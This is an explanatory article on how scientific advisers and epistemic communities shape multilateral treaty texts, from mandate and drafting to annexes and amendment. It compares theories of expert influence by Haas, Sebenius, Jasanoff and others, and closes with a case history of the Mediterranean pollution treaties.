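# How scientists and expert networks shape the text of treaties

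## How a treaty is drafted and where experts come in

A multilateral treaty is a written agreement among several states that binds them under international law. Many deal with technical matters, such as chemicals in the upper atmosphere, the outer edge of the seabed, the detection of underground explosions, or the number of whales a fleet may kill. Their texts contain formulas, lists of substances, numerical limits and monitoring arrangements. Diplomats without scientific training could hardly have devised these alone, so experts worked them out and governments agreed to them. Political scientists, historians and lawyers disagree about how far the experts determined what the governments signed.

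The word "expert" covers several kinds of people. A scientific adviser is anyone with specialist knowledge who advises a government, a negotiation or a treaty body. "Epistemic community" is a narrower term. *Introduction* (1992), the political scientist Peter Haas's opening article for a journal issue on the subject, defines it as a network of professionals who share values, causal beliefs, tests of validity and a policy aim. A scientific adviser may or may not belong to such a network.

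### From mandate to binding text

Before states negotiate a treaty, someone has to persuade them that there is a problem, and scientists often do this by publishing their findings or taking them to officials. Negotiations formally start with a mandate, which only governments can give. For environmental treaties, the mandate is usually a resolution of the UN General Assembly or the UN Environment Assembly, or a decision by the parties to an existing treaty. The resolution normally sets the objective and the conditions for taking part, as Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues (2024) explain in the *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook*. States then meet as a negotiating committee and adopt their own rules of procedure.

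A mandate can settle a good deal before drafting begins. In 2011 the parties to the UN climate convention asked for a new outcome "applicable to all Parties" by 2015. This meant they had decided which countries the Paris Agreement would cover four years before they agreed on its text.

The next step is a first draft, and there is no fixed rule about who writes it. For the Stockholm Convention on persistent pollutants, the negotiating committee asked the secretariat (the permanent staff who serve a negotiation or treaty) to prepare a basic text. For the biosafety protocol on modified organisms, the secretariat drafted only the less controversial provisions. Countries sent in proposals on the rest, and the chair turned these into a negotiating text, which was very cluttered by the last planned session. Delegations sometimes argue at length over whose version to start from, according to *Texts*,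 Allan and Chasek's guide to studying negotiations through their documents.

Wording already in a draft treaty stays there until somebody objects, but new wording needs a sponsor. Outside scientists cannot sponsor it themselves because they attend negotiations, if at all, as observers, who generally may not negotiate text or take part in decisions. They need a delegation, a chair or a secretariat official to add their proposed wording to the draft.

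Delegates put square brackets around any text that at least one party objects to, whether it is a word, a paragraph or a whole document. Allan and Chasek report that before the last round of talks on the Paris Agreement, the sentence on global warming contained six bracketed versions of the temperature limit, including "below 1.5 °C", "well below 2 °C" and "as far below 2 °C as possible". Readers of that draft can see the options but not which countries wanted them, because negotiators have largely stopped attributing options to states.

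Little of the bargaining happens in the full meeting. Chairs send hard questions to contact groups, then to smaller informal groups, then perhaps to a closed drafting group of a few delegates. The final text of the Paris Agreement came out of an informal group of this kind. Lawyers review the draft near the end. In Paris, their group, which had eleven core members, checked that the draft was clear and that its six language versions agreed, but had no authority to reopen points of substance.

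Adoption fixes the form and content of the text. At an international conference, it requires a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting unless states choose another rule, and in practice they prefer consensus. A separate step, authentication, establishes the text as definitive. After authentication, no state can change a provision on its own, and even correcting an error follows a set procedure, which the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* describes.

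Adopting a treaty does not bind any state to it. States usually sign the treaty and then ratify it, by completing their domestic procedures and formally consenting to be bound. A state that did not sign can accede later with the same legal effect. The treaty enters into force once enough states have joined (fifty for the Stockholm Convention). Experts may still advise a government on whether to join, but they can no longer change the wording. Most environmental treaties forbid reservations, the declarations by which a state exempts itself from particular provisions, so a state that joins must accept the whole text.

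### Conventions, protocols, annexes and commissions

States often split a subject between two treaties. A framework convention sets out general duties, principles and institutions. A protocol is a later, separate treaty under the convention that adds specific obligations and binds only the states that join it. The standard example is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and its Montreal Protocol. The split matters for experts because states can adopt a framework convention while the science is still unsettled and set the numbers later, in the protocol.

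An annex is a part attached to a treaty. Negotiators normally reserve annexes for procedural, scientific, technical or administrative material, such as lists of chemicals or species. In a few treaties, the annex contains the main commitments.

Articles and annexes differ most clearly in how they are amended. To amend an article, a party sends a proposal to all the others, commonly six months before the meeting that will consider it. The parties adopt it, often by a three-fourths majority, and then each state has to ratify the change before it is bound. This "opt-in" procedure can be very slow. In December 2012 the parties to the Kyoto Protocol adopted an amendment with new commitments for 2013 to 2020. It needed acceptance by 144 states and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to govern.

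Many treaties have an "opt-out" procedure for technical annexes, under which a change takes effect after a set time for all parties except those that object in writing. The Montreal Protocol also allows "adjustments", which are decisions by the parties that change certain existing obligations without ratification. Where drafters put a number in a treaty therefore affects how easily the parties can later change it in response to scientific advice.

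A conference of the parties, at which all member states meet every year or two, usually takes such decisions. Fisheries and whaling treaties tend to have a commission, a standing body of member states that sets limits such as the permitted catch. A scientific committee recommends a figure to the commission, and the member states decide whether to adopt it.

### How experts take part

Some experts work outside the negotiation as independent assessors. They may write a scientific assessment, a report in which an organised group of experts summarises for governments what is known on a question. Consultants and secretariat staff do similar work on a smaller scale, and governments can accept part of it and reject the rest. For example, the joint secretariat of three chemicals and waste treaties once published technical papers on two subjects. The first was illegal shipments, and the parties agreed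 to do more work on them. The second was how the review mechanism of one of the treaties might serve as a guide for another, the Rotterdam Convention, and the parties rejected the proposed procedure.

Other experts sit on national delegations. Unlike outsiders, they can speak and propose wording during negotiations, but they speak for a government and must follow its instructions. Haas advises researchers to look for members of an epistemic community on delegation lists, as well as among the people who draft background reports or brief diplomats.

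A negotiating body can also create its own technical group. According to Kulovesi and colleagues, such a group usually has roughly 30 to 60 members, chosen for their qualifications and for geographical balance. They give expert advice and do not represent national positions, but they are generally expected to avoid open criticism of their own government's position. The group's report should contain recommendations only if the governments asked for them. Any government may later disown the results, although other delegations will expect a government that sent a participant to stand by a report its expert accepted. Referring an issue to such a group does not always mean that governments are waiting for an answer. Kulovesi and colleagues also recommend more technical discussion as one way to handle an issue on which delegates are stuck.

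Finally, a treaty may provide for a standing committee that works after the treaty is adopted. The Stockholm Convention has a committee of government-designated specialists in chemical assessment or management, who review proposals to add chemicals to the treaty. By contrast, the scientific advisory bodies of the UN conventions on climate change and biodiversity are open to every party, so national delegations sit on them and negotiate the conclusions.

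A group's title doesn't reliably show whether its members are specialists. The United Nations has often set up a "group of governmental experts" on subjects such as weapons and information security. Governments or the UN Secretary-General pick the members, who may be mainly diplomats. Such a group's report is evidence of what governments could agree on, and much weaker evidence of what specialists think.

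### Four places in the text

Expert work can appear in a treaty in four places, and the same expert group may succeed in one and fail in another.

- **Scope**, or what the treaty covers. The biosafety protocol applies to living modified organisms that result from modern biotechnology, a category that comes from the laboratory.
- **Definitions and formulas.** The Minamata Convention on mercury has a definition of the "best available techniques" for cutting emissions.
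- **Numbers and lists.** The original Montreal Protocol held each party's consumption of a listed group of chemicals to its 1986 level.
- **Clauses on revision.** Under the Paris Agreement, governments must periodically take stock of collective progress in the light of the best available science.

The words around an expert's phrase can change its force. Under the Minamata Convention, for example, a technique counts as "available" only if it is economically and technically viable, with costs and benefits taken into account, for the country and the facility in question. This definition gives governments considerable discretion in applying an engineering term. Verbs matter as much. "Shall" creates an obligation, "should" expresses an expectation, and adding "as appropriate" can weaken either. The Paris Agreement obliges each party to submit a national climate plan but not to achieve the target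 in it, even if that target is scientifically sound.

Negotiators sometimes leave a term vague on purpose so that both sides can accept it, and they may do so even when experts have a good definition to offer. A missing definition therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the experts lacked one.

### Why influence is hard to prove

When a treaty contains a limit that scientists recommended, their recommendation may not be the reason it is there. The leading states may have wanted the same limit for their own reasons, for example because their industries could already meet it. Allan and Chasek make the same point about campaign groups, which claim victory when their wording appears in a final text, although some countries may separately have supported similar wording.

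The way advisers are selected makes it harder to tell whether they influenced policy. Governments appoint the advisers on their delegations and nominate most members of technical committees, so a government that has already made up its mind can choose specialists who agree with it. Their advice will then seem to have shaped the policy, when the policy actually determined who was chosen to give the advice. Advisers who want to be heard may also limit their recommendations to what they think governments will accept.

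The written record of a negotiation is incomplete. Late trades between unrelated issues leave no trace in the drafts, and some drafts disappear from official websites after the meeting. Much of the text takes shape in informal sessions, of which negotiators seldom keep detailed records. Kulovesi and colleagues warn delegates that the outcome on their issue may depend more on the overall balance of the package than on the issue's merits, so negotiators may keep or drop a number for reasons unrelated to it. To fill these gaps, historians turn to the people who were present, who are often the only witnesses but have reputations to protect. Scientists may remember their briefing as decisive, while diplomats may give that role to a compromise they reached.

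Haas thinks that expert networks often matter, but he sets a demanding standard for proving it. The researcher must identify the network's members and their beliefs, trace what they did and when decision-makers responded, name other credible outcomes that the network's influence prevented, and test rival explanations for what governments did. A robust study compares countries and organisations where the network was active with others where it was not, and examines policy before, during and after that activity. Few studies manage all of this for a single treaty, because there is only one negotiation and no version of it without the scientists to compare it with.

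The evidence comes in several kinds, each with different weaknesses. Case histories draw on interviews, archives and memoirs. They can uncover a private briefing or a change of instructions that doesn't appear in any draft, but they depend on the witnesses just described. Text comparison sets an expert paper beside successive drafts and the final treaty. It gives the firmest evidence that wording passed from the paper into the treaty, and of how negotiators changed it, but it doesn't show why they accepted it. Treaty commissions allow something closer to a measurement, because each year scientists recommend a limit, member states adopt one, and anyone can calculate the gap. Even a small gap needs careful interpretation, because the scientists may have moderated their advice beforehand.

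Comparisons across many treaties can show whether agreements with scientific bodies differ systematically from those without them, but states may create such bodies mainly where they already intend to cooperate. Experiments avoid this problem by giving scientific information to only some participants, chosen at random. This isolates the information's effect, though in a setting much simpler than a real negotiation. Because the international assessments of artificial intelligence are still under way, researchers can also record who appointed the experts, what governments asked of them and what they wrote, before anyone knows the political outcome or can claim credit for it.

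## Theories of how experts affect what states agree

A number that first appeared in a scientific paper can end up in a treaty for several reasons. The scientists may have changed what governments wanted, or helped gather support for something some governments already wanted. Scientists and officials may have worked out the number together, or delegates may have accepted it because they trusted the body that produced it. Scholars have built a theory around each possibility, and each theory predicts different evidence in a negotiation's drafts, dates and instructions to delegates.

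### Epistemic communities

Haas's 1992 article introduced an issue of the journal *International Organization* on knowledge, power and policy coordination between states. He objected that most theories of international relations assume a government knows its interests and how to pursue them. On questions such as how to avoid nuclear war or whether the ozone layer is in danger, it may know neither. It then turns to specialists, and their advice partly shapes what it sees as its interests.

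Haas's definition spells out the four things that members of an epistemic community share:

- **Principled beliefs**, the values that give them a reason to act.
- **Causal beliefs**, an analysis of what produces the problem, from which they work out which policies would lead to which results.
- **Notions of validity**, their own criteria for weighing and accepting knowledge in their field.
- **A policy enterprise**, a set of practices directed at certain problems, presumably in the conviction that human welfare will benefit.

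Members of an interest group share values but not a causal analysis, and the reverse is true of a profession. Economists as a whole are therefore a profession, while Keynesians, or the followers of one school of development economics, may form an epistemic community. Members of an epistemic community need not be natural scientists, and they may all live in one country.

Haas describes a sequence of uncertainty, interpretation and institutionalisation. Uncertainty is greatest where a policy's success depends on what other states do, or where the policy has many consequences and officials can estimate only some of them. Leaders often do not notice how little they understand until a crisis. Haas thinks such moments weaken ordinary politics because leaders cannot tell who their allies are or which course will keep them in power, and because the usual procedures may stop working.

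Experts interpret raw data for ministers, who need to know how a process works and what will follow from acting or failing to act. Experts can also show how one problem affects another, help a government see what it stands to gain or lose, and draft a policy. They narrow the options before politicians choose by ruling some out as unworkable.

In the last stage, institutionalisation, members of the community take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become part of the routine. Officials they have persuaded in one country influence officials in others. Haas argues that cooperation can then continue even after the states that first pressed for it have lost the power to compel it.

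One of the issue's case studies, by William Drake and Kalypso Nicolaïdis, concerns trade in services such as banking and insurance. According to the summary in Cross (2013), *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, governments did not at first discuss services as trade and thought opening these markets was risky. A network of services experts persuaded them to widen the scope of the world trade negotiations to include services. Once governments had accepted the idea, the network's influence declined.

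Persuasion does not always lead to a treaty. Haas mentions the talks on international commodity arrangements, which collapsed after new knowledge convinced people that cooperation would bring no joint gains. A researcher who looks only at signed treaties will miss this kind of influence.

Haas writes that expert networks influence the form of particular policies, but he concedes that how far states follow the experts' preferences still depends strongly on the distribution of power among those states. He bases this partly on John Ikenberry's study of the British and American economists who helped plan the economic order after the Second World War. In that case, experts could agree only on matters away from the main political fight. If this holds for treaties in general, expert work should appear more often in definitions and formulas than in the limits that cost powerful states money.

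If the theory is right, a drafting record should show the experts' analysis first, then a briefing or an appointment, then new instructions to a delegation, and finally the text. Among governments with similar industries, those that employ members of the community should also move earlier.

### Bargaining, costs and power

In the same journal issue, James Sebenius, a negotiation analyst who had spent three years on the US delegation to the Law of the Sea talks, criticizes Haas's approach. In *Challenging Conventional Explanations of International Cooperation* (1992), he points out that an epistemic community ultimately exercises its influence through bargaining, but Haas's approach has almost no theory of bargaining. Sebenius describes an epistemic community as a natural coalition of "believers" who care less about material gain than about growing into a winning coalition, one with enough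 adherents to make their policy effective. Opponents may form a blocking coalition that prevents this.

His central idea is the zone of possible agreement. A state can accept a treaty only if it expects the treaty to be at least as valuable to it as having no treaty. The zone consists of every treaty that meets this condition for all the states whose consent is necessary. Experts can change what a state expects by showing that a treaty would bring larger benefits or that having no treaty would be worse.

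Suppose country A will not sign a treaty that cuts a pollutant by less than 20 percent, and country B will not accept a cut of more than 30 percent. They could agree on any figure from 20 to 30 percent. If a new report convinces B that the pollutant harms its own crops, B may accept cuts of up to 50 percent. The range of possible agreements would then be 20 to 50 percent, but the report would not determine where in that range the two countries settle. Both could believe the scientists and still argue over whether to cut by 25 or 45 percent.

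Sebenius has some evidence that this range can be wide. In an exercise he describes, experienced negotiators from many countries played the two sides of a deal between a Middle Eastern country and a multinational company. Each side's confidential instructions fixed how much every issue was worth to it. Their agreements were spread widely across the zone. Since the interests were the same each time, they could not alone explain the differences. However, the exercise had only two parties and far fewer constraints than a conference of a hundred states.

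Other scholars give experts a smaller part. Stephen Krasner argued in 1991 that the main disputes over international telecommunications and satellites were about who got what. He saw states as choosing among points on the Pareto frontier, the set of agreements that cannot be improved for one party without making another worse off. In his account, relative power determined the choice, because a powerful state can change the payoffs, decide who takes part and set the rules. Sebenius agrees that the states had conflicting preferences, but he doubts that they had reached the frontier. To show that they had, Krasner would have needed to show that no other arrangement was better for everyone. Where such an arrangement exists, an expert who finds it can offer even the strongest state a better agreement.

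Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta made a similar argument about costs in 1994. They argued that a country that suffers badly from pollution and can reduce it cheaply will push for a strict treaty, while a country in the opposite position will resist one. This theory is simple and easy to test, but it still leaves a role for experts, because somebody has to estimate the damage and the cost of reducing pollution. A government may change its position when those estimates change.

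In the most sceptical version, science only justifies positions that governments take for other reasons. Haas accepts that this happens, since officials may seek advice to legitimise a policy they have already chosen, to defend waiting, or to have someone to blame later. He adds that experts brought in for such reasons sometimes steer the policy towards goals the politicians didn't intend. The sceptical version is most convincing where a government's position is older than the advice it cites, or where the government changes advisers but keeps its position. If costs decide, changes of position should also follow cheaper substitutes or new markets more closely than scientific reports.

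### Framing

Karen Litfin and Sheila Jasanoff dispute the assumption, shared by both of these accounts, that knowledge is something experts have and governments receive. Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994), a study of the ozone negotiations, gives a large role to knowledge brokers, who turn research findings into language that officials can use. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Jasanoff found that US regulatory agencies and the expert committees that advise them negotiate over which questions count as scientific and which as political. She later used the term "co-production" for the way knowledge about the world and arrangements for governing it take shape together.

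A chemist can describe a pollutant by its concentration in the air, by the amount each country releases in a year, or by the harm it will do over a century. All three descriptions may be accurate, but each makes a different group of countries look most responsible and suggests a different kind of limit. The choice of unit may therefore settle much of what is at stake before delegates argue over the number, and regulators may have influenced that choice as much as chemists did.

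Demortain (2017) also draws on science and technology studies to question whether an epistemic community can own the relevant knowledge. International bureaucracies employ their own experts and shape the data their programmes depend on. A secretariat official who prepares a basic text for negotiators, as happened with the Stockholm Convention, may belong to both the expert network and its audience.

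This view is closer to Haas's than it looks. Haas also believes that specialists bring interpretations with them and that society influences what they study. He says his approach concerns the political influence of advice, not whether the advice is correct. But he expects specialists to correct many of their distortions over time as they test one another's claims, and he thinks their beliefs can withstand pressure from politicians. The views differ over whether the experts had reached their view before policy-makers began to shape the question.

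Dated documents can help distinguish these theories. If Haas is right, the causal analysis and the main categories should appear in the research literature before officials take an interest. If Litfin and Jasanoff are right, the categories should change as officials ask for something they can administer, and the treaty's wording should resemble a broker's summary more than it resembles the original papers. Comparing texts only from the experts' final report onward would miss these changes, because the report may already contain the officials' choices.

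The framing account is hard to refute because scientists and officials talk to each other in almost every technical negotiation. It is more informative when a researcher can identify an alternative frame that was available at the time, and show who dropped it and how the treaty would have differed under it.

### Advice that governments trust

Haas notes that governments often react differently to the same expert consensus. The studies he cites include comparisons of how the United States and Britain assessed the cancer risk of the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin, and of how Canada and the United States regulated the weedkiller alachlor.

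Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson argue in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006) that an assessment has influence when its audience finds it salient, credible and legitimate. It is salient if it bears on a decision the audience has to make, credible if the audience believes its technical claims, and legitimate if the audience considers it fair, particularly in how it took account of their concerns and circumstances. Each government judges these things for itself, so a report that American officials consider excellent may carry little weight in a country whose scientists had no part in it.

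Haas used a related idea, "usable knowledge", in his 2004 article *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* According to Cross, he argued there that expertise is most powerful when people see the experts as having integrity and being free from political interference. This conflicts somewhat with the emphasis on legitimacy, because involving governments may make a report more legitimate in their eyes but less credible. Designers of scientific bodies therefore have to balance credibility against legitimacy, and the best balance may differ between treaties.

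The organisation account predicts that identical findings will be received differently depending on who presents them. Governments that nominated authors or reviewed drafts should accept the findings more readily than those that did not. The account is also most useful for explaining revision clauses, because these often name the body whose advice the parties will use later.

The theory that governments follow reports they find credible is vulnerable to circular reasoning, because a researcher who knows that a government followed a report can easily conclude that the government found it credible. The theory can be tested only if someone measures trust separately, preferably before the report comes out. Countries that are wealthier or more interested in the subject also tend to participate more, so a country that sent many scientists may have been ready to agree anyway. A more convincing test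 would look at cases where the advisory body changed while costs and alliances stayed roughly the same.

### Identifying a community before the outcome

The theory of epistemic communities becomes circular if researchers recognise a community mainly because its policy won. They cannot then use the community to explain why the policy won.

Haas recommends looking for an expert community's shared beliefs in its members' early publications, testimony to legislatures, speeches, biographies and interviews. Where experts use formal models, he suggests checking whether their key variables and equations agree. Much of this material has a date on it, so a researcher could in principle list the members and publish the list before a negotiation begins. The list would also include the side that later lost, which matters because one field can contain rival communities. Jeremy Youde, for example, has described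 competing communities with different views on the causes of AIDS.

Readers of the 1992 issue disagree even about which of its cases are epistemic communities. Haas counts five epistemic communities and two groups that only resemble them, and says the studies of banking regulators and postwar economists help to show the difference. Cross, summarising the same issue two decades later, calls both the regulators and the economists epistemic communities. Adler (1992), in *The Emergence of Cooperation*, describes the American arms-control experts whose idea led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as several factions with common ground against their rivals. He says this raises the question of how coherent a community must be. Claire Dunlop complains that Haas never made clear which of the four shared features best explains what members want.

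Cross's restatement tries to replace a yes-or-no definition with a matter of degree. She argues that a community's strength depends on its internal cohesion, which she divides into selection and training, the frequency and quality of meetings, professional norms, and common culture. A group needn't score highly on all four. She also includes diplomats, generals, judges and clergy, because she thinks professionalism holds these groups together better than science does. She disagrees with Haas about crises, arguing that uncertainty is normal in international politics and that more of it does not necessarily give experts more influence.

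She also uses the older example of cholera. Scientists long disagreed about whether a microbe or foul vapours caused the disease. After they reached a consensus in the late 1890s, governments could adopt international sanitary guidelines for the first time. This suggests that expert agreement can matter a great deal, although it doesn't show whether the scientists' social ties or better evidence produced the consensus.

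Her more recent evidence comes from the European Union. Senior military representatives told her in 2009 interviews that they reached consensus without difficulty. She also reports that when their capital has given them a rigid position contrary to the group's view, such officers often stay away from the meeting and send a deputy to read it out. This is a good sign of loyalty to colleagues but weaker evidence of influence, because much of it comes from the officers themselves and concerns EU defence planning, where the members meet constantly.

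Measuring cohesion in advance is an improvement, and Cross presents its link to influence as a hypothesis for others to test. But some of her other changes make testing harder. If a cohesive group of ambassadors can be an epistemic community, the same people may both give the advice and negotiate the treaty, and a drafting record then cannot show advisers persuading negotiators. She also proposes identifying a community partly by asking whether a committee produces outcomes beyond its formal function, which comes close to using the result to pick the cause. Her questions about common training and informal meetings avoid this problem.

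The wider definition still excludes some groups. Political scientists at their annual conference don't qualify, because they have no common policy aim. In *The Limits of Epistemic Communities* (2015), Cross concluded that two EU bodies, the European Defence Agency and the EU Intelligence Analysis Centre, were not epistemic communities either, even though each employed high-level security experts.

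Another difficulty with the theory is that it attaches many conditions to experts' success. Cross lists more than ten, condensed from Anthony Zito's summary of several earlier studies. Experts do better when they have access to top decision-makers, when the data are quantitative, when rivals are divided, and when their aims fit the norms of existing institutions. The last condition is a problem for the theory because sceptics would also expect governments to accept advice that fits what institutions already favour. In his own study, Zito deliberately chose an easy test, the EU's policy on acid rain. He concluded that European expert communities have most influence early on, while the costs of change are still unknown. Bargaining theorists could agree, and add that interests become decisive once the costs are clear.

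### Shared values as strength or bias

Critics are most suspicious of the common values in Haas's definition, but he considers them essential. Experts cannot recommend a limit on a pollutant from scientific findings alone; they also need some view of which harms matter. Shared convictions help them stay together when their ideas are unpopular, and Haas expects these convictions to help them resist the temptation to tell politicians what they want to hear.

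Ronald Krebs suspects that members of expert communities may be pursuing professional advantage or reflecting the culture and strategic interests of their own countries. Sebenius and Dunlop argue that a community that wants results has to engage in politics and will end up bargaining like everyone else. If so, governments may listen because the experts have useful allies. Haas also mentions the democratic objection that handing decisions to specialists gives the public less say in them.

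Haas proposes a behavioural test that could help distinguish expertise from advocacy. If new evidence undermined the causal beliefs of an epistemic community, its members would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on. As a related example, he cites the US Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, who personally opposed abortion but resisted pressure to oppose it publicly on medical grounds. One official's restraint proves little about networks, but researchers could look for similar conduct where the evidence conflicts with experts' preferences.

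Experts' findings rarely conflict with the cause they support, because experts usually join a cause that fits their findings. A group whose recommendations become stricter with every new result, whatever the result, deserves suspicion. A group that sometimes recommends a weaker measure than its allies want is more plausibly following the evidence. Neither pattern shows whether governments listened, since a partisan group can be very effective and a scrupulous one can have no influence.

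### Rival predictions

Every account described here could explain why a number proposed by experts appears in a treaty's final text, so its presence does not show which account is right. Researchers can learn more from the order of events, differences between governments, and what negotiators changed. Different accounts can also be true of different parts of one treaty, for instance if an expert community defined the problem and bargaining set the limit.

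| Account | What the record should contain | Where expert work is most likely to appear | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Expert analysis, then briefings or appointments, then new instructions, then text. Governments with members in office move first. | Scope, definitions and formulas | Governments took the same positions before they had contact with the experts, or without any |
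| Bargaining coalition | Experts recruit allies. Negotiators trade concessions, and the final figure lies between the experts' proposal and what reluctant states will accept. | Numbers and lists, usually in altered form | The expert proposal passes unchanged despite strong opposing interests and no concessions elsewhere |
| Costs and power | Positions follow costs, markets and the wishes of leading states. Governments cite science selectively, often after deciding. | Wherever the advice suits the leading states | A powerful state accepts a costly duty after new findings, with no change in its costs or alliances |
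| Framing | Categories change as scientists and officials work together. The text resembles a broker's summary more than the original research. | Scope, and the units and categories in definitions | The experts' categories predate official interest and reach the treaty unaltered |
| Trusted organisation | Similar findings get different receptions depending on who produced them. Governments that took part accept them more readily. | Clauses on revision, and lists that a standing committee maintains | Governments respond alike to advice from bodies they trust and bodies they distrust |

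## The Mediterranean pollution treaties: a case history from interviews

Haas developed his theory of epistemic communities partly through one case, the attempt by Mediterranean states to reduce pollution in the sea they share. He told its history in an article, *Do Regimes Matter?* (1989), and a book, *Saving the Mediterranean* (1990). He argues that cooperation gave marine scientists and their allies more power inside their own governments, which then changed their policies. Later researchers accept much of this history but disagree about how much the scientists achieved.

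In 1975 the coastal states adopted the Mediterranean Action Plan, a programme of research, planning and lawmaking under the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). A year later they signed the Barcelona Convention, a framework treaty, together with protocols on dumping at sea and on oil spills and other emergencies. On 17 May 1980 they completed a protocol on pollution from land-based sources, such as towns, factories and rivers. Most of the sea's pollution comes from land, so this protocol is the best place to look for the scientists' influence.

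### From oil to rivers and sewage

In the early 1970s, officials in the region worried mostly about oil. Tar washed up on beaches, and people assumed it came from tankers. Other pollution was harder to trace. *Hazardous Substances and the Helsinki and Barcelona Conventions* (Selin and VanDeveer, 2002) notes that many coastal states lacked the expertise and equipment to monitor it. Concern was growing mainly among European scientists and policy-makers.

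Frantzi (2007), in *Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, summarises Haas's account of what happened next. At a series of scientific meetings, researchers identified many other pollutants and concluded that the most important sources were on land. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization drafted a treaty in 1974. Later that year, Mediterranean governments asked UNEP, then two years old, to guide the work. With help from forty marine experts, UNEP drew up a much broader plan that included seven monitoring and research projects.

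These projects were the start of MED POL, the plan's programme for measuring pollution. In its first phase, from 1975 to 1980, it set up research centres and trained scientists. It also began to standardise methods, because laboratories around the sea measured pollution in very different ways. Governments chose national research centres to take part, and UNEP gave most of the resources to the countries that needed them most.

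Haas thinks this support politically strengthened the network that had helped to create the plan. Scientists with new equipment, foreign colleagues and data that nobody else had were harder for their governments to ignore. Some of them, or officials who shared their views, gained authority over environmental policy and pressed for controls at home and stronger protocols abroad.

One of the network's most influential findings came from a 1978 study by several UN agencies, which estimated that up to 80 percent of the sea's pollution came from land. Frantzi reports that the agencies had used a rapid assessment method instead of real measurements and later withdrew the report because of errors, but its main conclusion still alarmed governments.

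However, the study came too late to explain why governments took up land-based pollution. The Barcelona Convention already had an article on it in 1976, and the European Community's member governments authorised negotiations on a protocol in November 1977. Earlier scientific meetings may have persuaded governments to act, but they also had as models two 1974 conventions that covered pollution from land, one for the Baltic and one for the north-east Atlantic.

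### What reached the 1980 protocol

The protocol's scope reflects the scientists' broad view of the problem. It covers waste from coastal outfalls and pollution carried by rivers, canals, underground watercourses and run-off. The Barcelona Convention had left out internal waters, but the protocol extends up each river to the "freshwater limit", the point where, at low tide and low flow, seawater makes the river appreciably saltier.

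Selin and VanDeveer, drawing on Haas's book, write that scientists generally regarded the Black Sea and the Mediterranean as a single watershed. Governments nevertheless left the Black Sea out of the convention to keep the Soviet Union from joining, and UNEP hardly protested. In the 1980 protocol, governments also postponed the rules on airborne pollution, leaving them to an additional annex.

Two annexes list the pollutants. Parties must eliminate pollution by substances in the first, which include mercury, cadmium, used lubricating oils and organohalogens (including DDT and PCBs). The drafters chose these mainly because they are toxic, break down slowly and tend to build up in living things. Parties must "strictly limit" pollution by those in the second annex, such as crude oil, cyanides, many other heavy metals and disease-causing microbes.

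These lists clearly rest on expert work, but much of it came from outside the Mediterranean network. In its *Proposal for a Council Decision concluding the Protocol to the Barcelona Convention* (1981), the European Commission told member governments that it had tried to base the protocol on the 1974 convention for the north-east Atlantic and to keep it consistent with a 1976 Community directive on dangerous substances in water. The Commission had reason to claim success, since it had been instructed to do this, but the protocol's wording supports its account. The directive's first list uses the same three criteria and begins with the same three groups of chemicals in the same order: organohalogen, organophosphorus and organotin compounds.

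A defender of Haas could reply that somebody still had to judge whether a borrowed list suited the Mediterranean and persuade governments to accept it. Scientists may well have done this, especially in countries outside the Community, but it is a smaller contribution than writing the list.

The protocol has no emission limits or deadlines. Parties agreed to set standards and timetables later for each substance in the first annex. They could take account of their economic capacity and need for development when carrying out their programmes. A two-thirds majority could adopt a programme, but a state unable to accept it only had to tell the others what it intended to do.

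MED POL had more influence on these later decisions. According to Selin and VanDeveer, the parties used its assessments when they agreed on thirteen "common measures" between 1985 and 1993. The first two were interim criteria for bathing water and for mercury. Jon Birger Skjærseth, who has also studied the plan, judged most of the thirteen quite vague. So the scientists' work led to new rules, but governments kept them loose.

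### Haas's comparison of countries and periods

Haas relied heavily on interviews with participants, and compared countries with one another and with their own earlier policies. He reports that governments in which the experts held office supported the plan more strongly than other governments did, that their pollution policies grew more alike, and that these changes came after the experts gained influence.

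In the early 1970s, Algeria's leaders saw pollution control as a threat to industrial development. Haas found that both Algeria and Egypt came to support the plan as marine scientists and their allies gained influence at home. These changes are hard to explain if we assume that a country's interests are fixed.

Haas also tested two rival explanations. The first was that the agreements reflected the power of France, the leading state in the region. In that case, they should have covered mainly the pollutants that concerned France, and cooperation should have weakened as French dominance declined. Instead, support for the plan grew, in France as well as in weaker states. The second was that rich northern countries imposed the plan on poorer southern ones, but he found that the negotiations had produced a compromise that represented both sides' interests.

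Ratification dates, which don't depend on anyone's memory, give some support to his account of Algeria and Egypt. Selin and VanDeveer's table of signatures and ratifications shows that Algeria did not sign the Barcelona Convention in 1976 but joined in 1981. Neither Algeria nor Egypt signed the land-based protocol in 1980, yet both joined it in 1983, before Spain, Italy and Greece. But the protocol set no limits or deadlines, so joining it committed a country to little. Ratification is also a poor guide to scientific activity. A laboratory in Haifa built up one of MED POL's better records of mercury in fish during the 1980s, although Israel did not ratify the protocol until 1991.

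If people from different governments separately describe the same sequence of events in Haas's interviews, that is good evidence that the events happened in that order. The interviews are much weaker evidence of what caused those events, since nobody interviewed could know what their government would have done without the experts.

Haas alone decided who belonged to the epistemic community, how strong it was in each country and how far each government's policy had changed, so knowing the outcome may have affected how he rated the experts. A second researcher could check this by rating the experts' positions from staff lists and ministry records without knowing what policy followed. Without such a check, the link between experts in office and converging policy depends a good deal on Haas's judgement.

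### French interests, aid and northern laboratories

Some of the best evidence against a purely scientific explanation comes from Haas's own book. Gabriela Kütting, in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements*, cites his finding that MED POL completed only two of the thirteen projects agreed by 1976. Haas wrote that France blocked money for several studies because their results might have undercut its position in the talks on the land-based protocol. France and other states were then arguing about which pollutants and which routes into the sea the protocol should cover.

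One of the unfinished studies concerned airborne pollution, the same subject that governments postponed in the protocol. This may be a coincidence, and it is unclear how much leverage France had, since UNEP paid for the plan until at least 1979. But if Haas is right about France's motive, a government helped decide what the scientists could know before they gave their advice. This fits Litfin and Jasanoff's view of science and policy better than the idea that experts first reach a conclusion and then persuade officials. Haas's willingness to report this episode also makes the rest of his history more believable.

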